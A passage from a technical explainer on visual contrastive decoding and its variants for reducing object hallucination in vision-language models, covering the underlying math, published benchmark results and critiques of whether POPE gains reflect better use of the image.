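- after the contrast: (1 + α)(E + P) − α(rE + P) = [1 + α(1 − r)]E + P

VCD adds the prior 1 + α times through the original run and subtracts it α times through the noised run, which leaves exactly one P. It therefore amplifies the visual evidence without changing the prior. With α at 1, VCD doubles the evidence if noise destroys all of it (r = 0), multiplies it by 1.5 if half survives (r = 0.5), and leaves it unchanged if noise has no effect on it (r = 1).

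The simple subtraction in Li, Holtzman and colleagues' method would remove the prior, including useful parts such as grammar, since (E + P) − (rE + P) = (1 − r)E. Ho and Salimans describe an equivalent of the VCD result for image generation, where the evidence for the label has an exponent of w + 1 while the prior probability of the image keeps an exponent of 1.

In the opening beach caption example, the prior favoured "volleyball" over "soccer" by 1 point, and the photograph added 0.8 for "soccer". If noise removes all the visual evidence, VCD doubles the 0.8 to 1.6, and "soccer" leads by 0.6.

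Suppose a much stronger prior favours the wrong word by 9 points, roughly as in the caption about the orange shirt. Without the contrast, the image must supply more than 9 points of evidence for the right word to win. With the contrast, 4.5 points would be enough, but the constraint removes any word more than 2.3 points behind the leader in the original run. VCD can therefore correct this kind of error only if the image supplies at least 6.7 points, about three quarters of what the right word would need without the contrast.

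VCD can't recover a detail that never reached the language model, because E is then zero. If the encoder mistook a knife for a fork, E is higher for "fork" than for "knife", so the contrast makes the model more likely to output "fork".

#### Other effects of noise

Real noise may also change the model's preferences in ways that have nothing to do with the visual evidence. If it adds some preference N to the noised run, the result becomes

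[1 + α(1 − r)]E + P − αN

so VCD subtracts whatever the noise has added. If noise makes the model more inclined to answer "no", for example, VCD pushes it towards "yes", whatever the picture shows.

VCD can remove an answer of "unknown" in this way. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to identify dishes in photographs and told them they could say they didn't know. This instruction usually had a stronger effect when the image was noisy, which is reasonable, but VCD then subtracts that stronger effect. Suppose the instruction raises "unknown" by 2 points relative to a wrong answer with the original image and by 3 points with the noised one. At an α of 1, the net increase is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, half of what it would be without VCD. In one real case, LLaVA-Mistral couldn't identify beef carpaccio in any of ten attempts. With the instruction in both runs, VCD made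 it answer "toast".

Without such an instruction, VCD produced only 3 "unknown" answers in 21,816 responses. The subtraction probably wasn't the main reason, because "unknown" never passed the plausibility constraint in a smaller sample. To preserve the effect of the instruction, Zhang, Jin and colleagues add a third run. They compute the contrast from two runs without the instruction and add it to the logits of a run on the original image with the instruction. This took 1.41 times as long as ordinary VCD with the instruction.

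### The original results

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, mostly in versions with about 7 billion parameters. They used direct sampling both with and without VCD. The table shows averages over five runs on POPE's COCO images, with the baseline (direct sampling alone) first and VCD second.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
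| LLaVA-1.5 | Random | 83.29 → 87.73 | 92.13 → 91.42 | 72.80 → 83.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Adversarial | 78.96 → 80.88 | 83.06 → 79.45 | 72.75 → 83.29 |
| Qwen-VL | Random | 84.73 → 88.63 | 95.61 → 94.64 | 72.81 → 81.91 |
| Qwen-VL | Adversarial | 82.26 → 84.26 | 89.97 → 85.84 | 72.61 → 82.05 |
| InstructBLIP | Random | 80.71 → 84.53 | 81.67 → 88.55 | 79.19 → 79.32 |
| InstructBLIP | Adversarial | 75.84 → 79.56 | 74.30 → 79.67 | 79.03 → 79.39 |

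Accuracy rose for every model, including on the popular questions and on the images from A-OKVQA and GQA. The largest gain was 5.8 points, for Qwen-VL on GQA's popular questions.

The gains had different sources. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL recognized more of the objects that were present, but their precision fell, especially on the adversarial questions, which test for the co-occurrence errors that VCD should reduce. The published precision and recall imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 14.8% of the absent objects with direct sampling and 21.5% with VCD. Its accuracy still improved because, out of 3,000 adversarial questions, it gave about 158 more correct "yes" answers and only 100 more false ones.

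InstructBLIP fits the intended explanation better. Its recall hardly changed, while its false "yes" answers to the adversarial questions fell from 27.3% to 20.3%.

Larger models also seem to benefit, but the evidence is limited. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 improved from 83.31% to 87.39% on the random questions and from 80.00% to 81.92% on the adversarial ones, much like the smaller version. For InstructBLIP, the published VCD results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions are identical, including the variation between runs. One set was probably copied by mistake, so we can't learn much from them about the effect of model size.

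#### MME and open-ended answers

Visual contrastive decoding raised the total score on the four MME subtasks about existence, number, position and colour from 565 to 605 for LLaVA-1.5, from 587 to 597 for Qwen-VL and from 380 to 448 for InstructBLIP. Qwen-VL's gain is small compared with the standard deviation of 31 points across its direct-sampling runs. Position scores rose for LLaVA-1.5 but fell slightly for the other two models. LLaVA-1.5's total for all ten perception subtasks rose from 1,279 to 1,364, while its total for the four cognition subtasks stayed at 353.

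Leng and colleagues evaluated longer answers on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 images with 60 questions. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rated each answer's accuracy and detail out of 10.

| Model | Accuracy, direct sampling | Accuracy, VCD | Detail, direct sampling | Detail, VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.23 | 4.15 | 3.54 | 3.85 |
| InstructBLIP | 3.84 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.69 |
| Qwen-VL | 4.76 | 6.69 | 3.46 | 4.46 |

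In one comparison, the VCD answer identified the *Mona Lisa* and got 9 for accuracy. The answer from direct sampling described an unnamed woman in profile with a patterned brown veil, and got 4. VCD was rated higher for all three models, but the ratings come from a single automated judge and a small set of images. Even with VCD, two of the three models scored below 5 for accuracy.

#### How much depends on the settings?

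Direct sampling is a weak baseline for yes-or-no questions because it sometimes picks the less probable answer. Leng and colleagues also tried other decoding rules with LLaVA-1.5 on the random POPE questions. These included top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens (k = 50), and top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (p = 0.9).

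| Decoding rule | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, temperature 1.5 | 79.28% | 86.97% | 7.69 |
| Top-k | 83.04% | 87.49% | 4.45 |
| Top-p | 84.91% | 87.82% | 2.91 |
| Top-k, temperature 0.7 | 85.17% | 87.94% | 2.77 |
| Greedy | 87.10% | 88.49% | 1.39 |

VCD helped most when sampling was most random. Adding it to direct sampling raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but switching from direct sampling to greedy decoding without VCD raised it by 3.8. Adding VCD to greedy decoding raised accuracy by another 1.4 points, with recall rising from 76.3% to 84.6% and precision falling from 97.3% to 91.8%. The model also answered "yes" for about 8% of absent objects, up from about 2%. Later studies examined whether such gains come from better use of the image.

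The plausibility constraint also makes sampling less random, since it removes improbable tokens before the draw. On MME, its setting, β, mattered more than the contrast strength, α. LLaVA-1.5's perception score stayed between 1,313 and 1,341 as α went from 0.25 to 1. With α at 1, the score rose from 1,299 to 1,474 as β went from 0 to 0.5. Without the constraint (β = 0), VCD scored only 20 points above direct sampling, less than the standard deviation between runs. These results suggest that much of the improvement on MME came from removing improbable tokens, but Leng and colleagues didn't separate the two effects by testing the constraint without the contrast.

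The amount of noise had no single best value. The perception score was 1,311 with 200 noise steps and about 1,340 with 500 or more. The total for the four hallucination subtasks peaked at 592 with 500 steps and fell to 558 with 999, slightly below the score for direct sampling.

### The cost of the second run

VCD needs no training, but it runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubles the computation. If the runs happen one after the other, each token also takes about twice as long. Ho and Salimans mention the same drawback in their own method. Cho and Kim propose a decoding method that needs only one run, and report that it reduces computation by up to half compared with other decoding methods.

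Running the two passes side by side can avoid much of this delay. *Temporal Contrastive Decoding* (2026), which applies a similar contrast to sound, reports that on Qwen2-Audio-7B each new token took about 26 milliseconds with or without the contrast, although processing the prompt took 157 milliseconds instead of 77. Memory use rose by only 1%. With few requests, a graphics processor spends most of the time per token loading the model's weights from memory, and both passes can use the same weights once they are loaded.

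These figures imply that a 100-token answer would take about 2% longer. A one-word answer, as on POPE, would take nearly twice as long, because most of the time is spent processing the prompt. The slowdown may be greater for images than for the three-second sound clips in this test, since an image can add hundreds of vectors to the prompt, and the model has to process them twice.

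## What else can the original run be contrasted with?

Visual contrastive decoding works best if the second run removes all the visual evidence, leaves the language prior unchanged and introduces no new biases. Adding noise to the image can fail to meet each of these conditions, so researchers have tried many other second runs since 2023. Most keep VCD's formula and plausibility constraint and change only the model's input or how the model processes it.

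Papers that propose new contrasts often compare their methods only with direct sampling. Leng and colleagues gained 3.8 points on POPE by switching LLaVA-1.5 from direct sampling to greedy decoding, so a gain of that size over direct sampling is weak evidence for a new design.

### Other versions of the image

Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared four kinds of second run on InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. Two of them, adding noise to the image and leaving it out, already existed. Lee and colleagues introduced downsampling, which shrinks each side of the image to 1/32 of its length and then enlarges it again, so that a 640 × 480 pixel photograph keeps only the detail of a 20 × 15 one.

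Their other addition, image editing, works on a different principle. If the question is whether the picture contains a fork, an image-editing model tries to put one in. The second run then sees false evidence instead of weak evidence, and almost always answers "yes". Suppose there is no fork, but the original run favours "yes" by 0.5 points and the edited image raises this to 4. With a contrast strength of 1, the result is 2 × 0.5 − 4 = −3, a clear "no". If a fork is plainly visible and the two leads are 3 and 4, "yes" still wins by 2. But if the fork is small and the original lead is only 1, the contrast turns a correct "yes" into a "no". (These numbers are invented.)

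The table gives average accuracy over the three models on the three kinds of POPE question and on MME.

| Second run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.5% |
| Noise (VCD) | 81.0% |
| Edited image | 81.4% |
| No image | 82.1% |
| Downsampled image | 82.4% |
| All four, equal weights | 83.0% |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 83.3% |

All of them beat the baseline, but that baseline appears to be direct sampling. LLaVA-1.5's baseline score on the random POPE questions is 83.2%, almost the same as the 83.3% Leng and colleagues report for direct sampling and well below their 87.1% for greedy decoding. Only downsampling, at 87.9%, clearly exceeds the greedy score on those questions.

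The best choice also varied. On the adversarial questions, editing raised InstructBLIP's accuracy to 82.9%, compared with 77.9% for noise, but it did not improve LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random questions. Every method turned some right answers into wrong ones, noise and downsampling most often. The methods corrected largely different errors, which is why Lee, Tsai and Chiu combined them.

#### Entropy as a guide

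Their combined method uses entropy to set the contrast strength. The more uncertain the model is in a degraded run, the more that run counts. Written to match VCD's formula, the rule is

contrasted logit = original logit + Σ e(i) × (original logit − degraded logit i)

where e(i) is the entropy of the next-token probabilities in degraded run i. If a run splits its probability evenly between "yes" and "no", its entropy is 0.69. If it gives "yes" 99%, the entropy is 0.056, and the run counts about a twelfth as much. On POPE, this reduces the influence of the edited images, which produce very confident answers.

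Entropy weights scored only 0.3 points higher than equal weights. There is also reason to doubt the principle behind them, because a degraded run that gives "yellow" a high probability for a black banana has low entropy, yet it exposes exactly the preference that the contrast is supposed to counter.

#### Coarse and fine views

A coarse image can also help a model decide where to look. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SECOND*, process the picture in up to four stages. For LLaVA-NeXT, these correspond to images 84, 168, 336 and 672 pixels wide. After each stage, the program adds patches from the next finer scale in the places that received the most attention, and it adds more of them when attention is widely spread. Each stage produces logits, which the final formula combines:

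contrasted logit = L4 + α(L4 − L3) + β(L3 − L2) + γ(L2 − L1)

L1 comes from the coarsest stage and L4 from the last and finest. β here is a contrast strength, not the plausibility threshold. If all three strengths are equal, the middle stages cancel out and leave L4 + α(L4 − L1), an ordinary contrast between the two. On POPE, such a single contrast reached the same best F1 as the full formula, 89.2%. On MMStar, a test of general visual reasoning, the full formula did better.

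With one version of LLaVA-NeXT, selecting patches raised accuracy on POPE's popular COCO questions from 87.7% to 88.6%, and adding the contrast step raised it to 89.7%. The contrast step increased recall from 80.1% to 85.1%, but the published figures imply that false "yes" answers also rose, from about 3% to 6% of questions about absent objects.

### No image at all

The original run can also be contrasted with a run without the image, which removes the visual evidence completely. M3ID, a 2024 method, subtracts the logits that the language model produces from the text alone. Language-contrastive decoding, from the same year, also uses a text-only language model and adjusts the contrast according to that model's confidence. Both methods rely on the assumption that the prior is the same with or without an image.

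Removing the image may not isolate the language prior, because vision-language models are trained to answer questions about pictures with the pictures provided, so a missing image is unfamiliar input. When Lee, Tsai and Chiu removed the image, InstructBLIP mostly gave answers other than "yes" or "no". The contrast can still work, because only the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" matters. In their comparison, removing the image gave higher accuracy than using noise in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. In a later experiment with LLaVA-1.5, described below, removing the image did not improve CHAIR-S over direct sampling in long captions.

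### A misleading instruction

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), also from 2024, keeps the image and changes the text. The second run's prompt includes an extra sentence such as "You are a confused object detector", which should make the model more likely to name objects that aren't in the image. In InstructBLIP, this sentence also affects the image vectors, because the component that extracts them takes the instruction as input. LLaVA's encoder and projector take only the image as input, so its image vectors stay the same.

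The second run still has the full image, so ICD works only if the instruction brings out the same mistakes the model makes in normal use. An instruction to be confused might instead make the model's answers vague or change their style.

In *ASCD*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) tested ICD and VCD on LLaVA-1.5 with 500 COCO images and found that both methods lowered attention to the image and raised attention to the text in the second run. Stronger noise and more extreme instructions produced larger shifts. These results don't show that the shift causes the methods' effects, but they suggest changing the attention directly.

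### Changes inside the model

Two earlier methods degrade the second run by withholding some of the image tokens, but they make nearly opposite choices about which to keep. SID (2024) keeps only tokens that the early layers treat as unimportant, on the assumption that the tokens with high attention carry the evidence. AvisC keeps tokens with unusually high attention, called "blind tokens", on the assumption that they carry little information about the object in question. Both assumptions may hold for some tokens, since high attention does not always mean useful information. SID's second run takes less computation than AvisC's because most of the image tokens drop out early.

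ASCD, the method of Wang, Aniri and colleagues, changes both runs. In one of their examples, a picture shows an orange with a blue tint, and the question is "What is the color of the orange here?". More attention to the text makes LLaVA-1.5 answer "orange", and more attention to the image makes it answer "blue". ASCD contrasts two such runs:

1. Before use, the program processes about 500 sample images and finds the attention heads that most often favour text over the image.
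2. In the first run, it increases those heads' attention scores for the image.
3. In the second run, it lowers the scores of the few image tokens that receive the most attention.
4. It combines the two runs as (1 + α) × first − α × second.

The program raises each score s to s + c|s| in the first run and lowers it to s − c|s| in the second. The absolute value matters because scores can be negative. With c = 0.5, a score of −2 rises to −1 in the first run, whereas multiplying it by 1.5 would lower it to −3.

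ASCD's results include greedy decoding, so less random sampling can't explain them. With greedy decoding, the method changed these scores:

| Model | CHAIR-S | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.2 → 35.6 | 85.4 → 86.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 31.6 → 21.8 | 83.9 → 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.2 → 24.4 | 87.7 → 88.9 |

ASCD improves the POPE score by about one point, or by 2.7 points for LLaVA-1.5 when the baseline is nucleus sampling. CHAIR-S falls much more, but the scores are reported without caption length or the share of real objects mentioned, so some of the improvement may come from captions that mention fewer objects. ASCD also left general ability intact. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.8% without ASCD and 57.9% with it, while VCD lowered the score to 55.1%.

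### A different image

In *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that noise leaves too much of the original picture intact. They had a model write answers from altered inputs and checked how many image-related words those answers shared with the normal ones. The overlap was over 30% with both VCD's noise and ICD's misleading instruction, but only 0.11% with a different picture.

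Their method, CICD, therefore gives the second run another photograph, together with the same question and the same answer so far. The additive rule shows what this should do. If the original evidence for the right answer over a wrong one is E, the evidence from the other picture is E′ and the prior is P, the contrast gives

(1 + α)(E + P) − α(E′ + P) = (1 + α)E + P − αE′

If the other picture favours neither answer, E′ is zero and the original evidence receives the full boost. But if both pictures contain a fork, the contrast counts against "fork" even though that answer is right. To make this unlikely, CICD uses CLIP to find the image least similar to the original among 40,504 COCO images.

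#### Useful and harmful priors

A language model also needs its prior for grammar and for completing words. Zhao and colleagues reason that such predictions stay the same whatever the picture shows, while predictions about objects, colours and positions change. At each token, they measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence D between the two runs' probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. If D is 0.0001 or less, CICD leaves the original logits alone. Otherwise it applies the contrast with a strength of

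α = 1 − log₁₀(D), limited to between 1 and 3

A divergence of 0.1 gives a strength of 2, and one of 0.01 gives 3. The contrast is therefore strongest when the two runs are similar but not quite the same. Zhao and colleagues treat this similarity as a sign that the prior is driving the prediction. The cutoff probably changes little, since VCD's formula already has almost no effect when the two runs agree.

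#### Results with another image

All of CICD's results come from sampling, and the baseline is direct sampling. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 64 or 512 tokens.

| Second run | CHAIR-S, short captions | CHAIR-S, long captions | Recall, long captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 54.6% | 72.6% |
| No image | 25.4% | 54.6% | 76.6% |
| Random other image | 21.6% | 46.6% | 76.7% |
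| Least similar image | 18.0% | 43.8% | 75.0% |

Recall, the share of the real objects that the captions mention, rose as CHAIR-S improved, and the long captions shrank only slightly, from 107 words to 103, so CICD did not improve CHAIR-S by leaving things out. Removing the image also increased recall, but had no effect on CHAIR-S in long captions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a random picture works about as well as a carefully chosen one. That is roughly true for long captions, but for short ones the random picture achieved less than half the improvement.

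On POPE, averaged over three image collections, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.9% on the random questions, compared with 85.3% with VCD and 84.8% with ICD. On the adversarial questions, it rose only from 77.0% to 78.6%. The benefit was smaller for newer models. Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR-S, for example, fell from 41.2% to 39.4%.

#### Priors that depend on the picture

CICD assumes that the prior comes from the text and stays the same when the picture changes. This fits a caption that begins "Some women are playing", but not the altered animals in VLMBias and CounterCount, where the model recalls the usual number of legs only after recognizing the animal. A picture of a kitchen won't make the model recall how many legs a puma has, so the second run lacks this part of the prior, and the contrast amplifies it together with the visual evidence instead of canceling it. The same argument applies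 to leaving out the image. Noise could work better if it hid the fifth leg but left the puma recognizable. This is a prediction from the additive rule, and the experiments on CICD don't test it.

### A learned negative image

In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object to noise for a different reason. A model sometimes describes a noisy picture correctly, and subtracting that run can then lower the right answer's score. They propose learning an input that brings out real hallucinations.

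They do this with preference data, which pair an image and a question with a good answer and a hallucinated one. Developers usually train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which increases the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. Only the ratio matters, so both probabilities can fall. For example, if the good answer falls from 20% to 5% and the bad one from 10% to 0.1%, the ratio still improves from 2 to 50. The lost probability may go to other unwanted answers.

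Decoupling Contrastive Decoding (DCD) avoids the comparison between the two answers. It makes a copy of the model's projector and trains the copy to make the hallucinated answers likely:

loss = −log p(hallucinated answer | question, negative projector(image))

The encoder and the language model don't change. A second copy of the projector can learn from the good answers in the same way. To answer a question, the model runs once with the normal or positive projector and once with the negative one, and VCD's formula combines the logits. In one example, the negative projector made the model report a motorcycle and people that were plausible in the picture but absent. In the additive rule, this deliberately gives the second run a preference for such objects, so that the subtraction removes that preference.

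Chen, Yan and colleagues tested DCD on only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared three second runs on a general test (SEED-Bench), a test with open-ended questions (MM-Vet), a test with misleading images and questions (HallusionBench) and POPE:

| Second run | SEED-Bench | MM-Vet | HallusionBench | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 84.7 |
| Noise | 57.0 | 24.4 | 39.0 | 85.7 |
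| Random other image | 57.4 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 86.1 |
| Negative projector | 58.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 86.3 |

The paper labels the POPE questions adversarial, but the scores match those it gives elsewhere for the popular questions. The learned version did best on every test and was the only one that did not lower the general score. Training on the good answers alone brought the MM-Vet score only to 24.3, so nearly all the benefit came from the hallucinated answers.

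But the large gain on MM-Vet depended on the training data. With three other preference datasets, the negative projector alone scored between 25.1 and 26.1. It also barely changed accuracy on the adversarial POPE questions (between 83.3% and 83.7%, compared with 83.5% before), where a method that had learned the model's typical hallucinations should have helped most.

DCD's main advantage over DPO was doing less harm. DPO lowered the SEED-Bench score to between 54.5 and 57.4, depending on the dataset, and with one dataset its accuracy on the random POPE questions fell to 74.0%. The comparison with VCD is less fair, because DCD always takes the most probable token, while VCD's scores on all three kinds of POPE question match those that Leng and colleagues published for direct sampling.

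### Strengthening the original run

The methods so far mostly try to improve the run they subtract. Like ASCD, several designs from 2026 also strengthen the visual evidence in the run they keep.

#### Positive-and-Negative Decoding

Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use three runs. A separate model, BLIP, compares the question with the image and produces maps of the relevant regions. In the positive run, the program amplifies these regions. In the negative run, it adds noise only to the places that all of BLIP's layers mark as relevant. The logits combine as

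contrasted logit = original + α × positive − γ × negative

This formula can change the prior, unlike VCD's. Suppose that the positive run multiplies the evidence E by k, the negative run reduces it to a share r, and the prior P is the same in all three. The result is

(1 + αk − γr)E + (1 + α − γ)P

The prior keeps its original weight when α equals γ, loses weight when γ is larger, and gains weight when α is larger. If there is no negative run (γ = 0) and k is only slightly above 1, the formula multiplies the evidence and the prior by almost the same number, which is nearly the same as lowering the temperature.

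This matters for the results. On the adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.0%, and the original and positive runs alone reached 83.1%, without any subtraction. Jiang and colleagues call their baseline greedy decoding. But its 83.0% on the random questions is typical of direct sampling, and the full method's 87.3% is about what Leng and colleagues got from greedy decoding alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from less random answers. (For these random questions, the published precision and recall also imply an accuracy of about 94%, so some of the figures must be wrong.)

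The newer Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 86.5% to 87.3% on the adversarial questions. For captions, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S fell from 51% to 46% and InstructBLIP's from 58% to 42%.

#### Visual evidence-guided decoding

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrast Where It Matters* that some hallucinations come from looking at the wrong part of the picture. A motorcycle, for instance, may lead the model to report a bicycle. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of 1,500 adversarial questions about absent objects. For 136 of these errors, the researchers covered the object that had attracted the most attention relative to its size. This corrected 23.5% of the answers, while covering another area of the same size corrected 2.2%. In such cases the visual evidence favours the wrong answer, and ordinary VCD may amplify the error.

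For questions about objects that were present, covering an object the model had recognized reduced the lead of "yes" over "no" by 3.3 points more than covering an equally large area elsewhere. When the model had missed the object, the difference was only 0.6 points.

VEGD first runs the model once to find the relevant region of the image. It selects six middle-layer attention heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate on a compact area, then averages their attention maps. This average pointed to the right object in 63% of cases, compared with 28% for an average over all heads. VEGD then covers the region in the second image and leaves the rest visible. For example, it may cover a fork but leave the dining table, so the second run can keep a prior triggered by the surrounding scene. Using a different photograph would lose that prior. While the model generates its answer, VEGD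 also directs attention in the last seven layers towards the region in both runs.

The last step depends on how much the two runs disagree. If the total difference between their probabilities is at least half of the maximum, VEGD applies the usual contrast with a strength of 1. Otherwise it adds the runs:

combined logit = original + 3 × degraded

When the two runs are almost identical, this roughly multiplies the logits by four, like a temperature of 0.25. A token that leads its only rival by 0.5 points then has a probability of 88% instead of 62%. Li, Wang and colleagues measured all their results with direct sampling, where this sharpening makes a large difference, and used a strict plausibility threshold of 0.4. They didn't test greedy decoding, which would show how much of the gain comes from better use of the image.

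On the COCO questions in POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.9%, compared with 83.4% for AvisC. On the adversarial ones, covering the region and combining the runs raised accuracy from 75.9% to 80.4%, and guiding the attention added another point. The method also reduced CHAIR-S in five more recent models by 3.6 points on average, with reductions in long captions ranging from 0.6 points for InternVL3-9B to 5.2 for DeepSeek-VL2-Small. Recall rose by 2.3 points, meaning the captions mentioned more of the real objects, so the models didn't avoid errors by saying less.

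### Medical images and sound

In medicine, the relevant region is often known in advance. *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an anatomical mask to direct the contrast to one part of a scan, and reports fewer hallucinations on chest X-rays, CT, brain MRI and eye ultrasound.

Models that process video with sound can report sounds based on what they see, such as a hammer blow when a hammer is visible, or report sights based on what they hear. In *MAD*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026) first ask the model whether a question requires the video, the audio or both. The probabilities of these three answers set the contrast strengths, so a question about a sound leads to a stronger contrast on the audio. The model must process four versions of the input for every token. The paper reports improvements of 8.7% and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni on two tests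 of such errors.

### Computation and assumptions

Zhao and colleagues processed both of CICD's images in one batch, which took only 10% more time and 5% more memory than ordinary decoding. Methods that need another model, a training phase or a third run add more overhead. The table lists the computation each method needs beyond one ordinary run.

| Method | Degraded input | Extra computation | Main assumption |
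|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Image with noise | One run | Noise hides evidence and leaves the prior |
| Downsampling | Image without fine detail | One run | The evidence is in the detail |
| Image editing | Image with the queried object added | One run and an image editor | False evidence changes the answer mainly when the object is absent |
| M3ID, language-contrastive decoding | Text only | One run without image tokens | The prior is the same without an image |
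| ICD | Image with a misleading instruction | One run | The instruction brings out typical errors |
| SID | Image tokens with little attention | One shortened run | Attention identifies the evidence |
| AvisC | Image tokens with very high attention | One run | These tokens say little about the question |
| ASCD | Less attention to the main image tokens | One run; choice of heads in advance | Too much attention to text causes errors |
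| SECOND | Coarser views of the image | Up to three earlier stages | Attention finds the right details |
| CICD | A different image | One run and an image search | The prior doesn't depend on the image |
| DCD | Image through a negative projector | One run; training in advance | Errors in the training data are typical |
| Positive-and-Negative Decoding | Noise on the relevant region | Two runs and BLIP | BLIP finds the evidence |
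| VEGD | Relevant region covered | One run and one search for the region | The model's own attention finds the evidence |

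## Do gains on yes-or-no questions come from better use of the image?

A method can raise a model's POPE score without improving its use of the image. If the model says "yes" too rarely, anything that makes it say "yes" more often will raise the score. Making the sampling less random will also help if the model samples its answers. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that these two effects explain nearly all of contrastive decoding's gains on POPE. They tested VCD and its relatives ICD and SID on Qwen-VL and on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5.

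### More "yes" answers, right and wrong

Yin and colleagues first tested VCD with greedy decoding, which has no randomness for VCD to remove. VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.1% to 88.6% on the random questions about COCO images, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on the adversarial questions about GQA images. Without VCD, the model answered "yes" to 39.2% of the COCO questions and 54.0% of the GQA questions, although "yes" is correct for half of each set.

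Because half the objects are present, accuracy and yes-rate together determine how often the model says "yes" to each kind of object:

"yes" to present objects = accuracy + yes-rate − 50%

"yes" to absent objects = yes-rate − accuracy + 50%

The last two columns of the table come from these formulas. The middle row of each group shows how the model answers when it receives only the noised image.

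| Questions | Run | Accuracy | Yes-rate | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Original image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | Noised image | 76.7% | 28.2% | 54.9% | 1.5% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Original image | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | Noised image | 71.5% | 41.3% | 62.8% | 19.8% |
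| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

VCD made the model answer "yes" more often, whether or not the object was in the image. On COCO, the rate of "yes" answers rose by 8.7 points for present objects and 5.7 for absent ones, so accuracy rose. On GQA, the rate rose by 6.4 points for present objects and 12.2 for absent ones, so accuracy fell.

In all 21 of the study's published comparisons with plain greedy decoding on POPE, VCD increased the share of absent objects to which the model said "yes". On A-OKVQA and GQA images, VCD lowered the accuracy of both LLaVA models on all three kinds of question, by 0.7 to 3.3 points.

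The yes-rate before VCD also depends on the test set-up. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (Liu, Deng and Zach, 2025) reported a yes-rate of about 77% for LLaVA-1.5 on adversarial GQA questions, compared with 54% in the other study. Different prompts or software may explain the gap. The paper's method takes the answer from whichever layer of the language model gives the lowest "energy" (a score computed from all the logits), usually the second-to-last. It happens to push answers towards "no", and it raised accuracy on these questions from 69.4% to 79.6%. On the popular COCO questions, where the model's yes-rate was already close to half, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 86.0% to 85.8%. A shift towards either answer can therefore look like progress if the model starts out favouring the other.

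### Why a noisy image produces "no"

The table contradicts VCD's assumption that noise makes the model more likely to report objects that aren't there. With the noised image, the model answered "yes" for slightly fewer absent objects, even on the adversarial questions, and it missed many more of the present ones.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to noise hiding objects. If no fork is visible in a blurry picture, "no" is a reasonable answer. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As they added more noise, the count fell to three, two and then zero. VCD, which contrasts the original run with a noised one, still gave "four".

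Removing the image altogether can have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues found that the model answered "yes" to a high proportion of GQA questions when it received no image. Without an image, the model falls back on its general tendency to answer "yes", whereas a noisy image provides some basis for answering "no".

In the additive rule, VCD reverses any preference that the noise adds. Let b be the extra push towards "no" that noise gives to every question (an idealization, since real noise affects some questions more than others). If the lead is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", then

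lead after the contrast = [1 + α(1 − r)]E + P + αb

where E is again the visual evidence, P the prior and r the share of the evidence that survives the noise. The last term pushes every answer towards "yes". Suppose that α is 1, half the evidence survives, b is 1 and the prior is zero. The contrasted lead is then 1.5E + 1:

| What the picture shows | Original lead of "yes" | Lead after the contrast |
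|---|---|---|
| A clearly visible fork | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| A small fork that the model misses | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| No fork, but a knife that resembles one | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Nothing like a fork | −4.0 | −5.0 |

The contrast corrects the answer about the small fork and creates a new error about the knife. Accuracy rises only if the test contains more questions like the one about the fork than like the one about the knife.

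Multiplying the evidence by 1.5 changes none of these answers under greedy decoding, because it can't turn a negative lead into a positive one. It can change an answer only when the prior and the evidence disagree. Suppose the picture shows a dining table without a fork, and the evidence E is −1 while the prior P is +1.2. The original lead is +0.2, which gives a false "yes". Without the extra push, the contrast would change the lead to −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3 and correct the answer, as VCD is meant to do. With the push, the lead is +0.7 and the answer is still "yes".

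### Two sham methods

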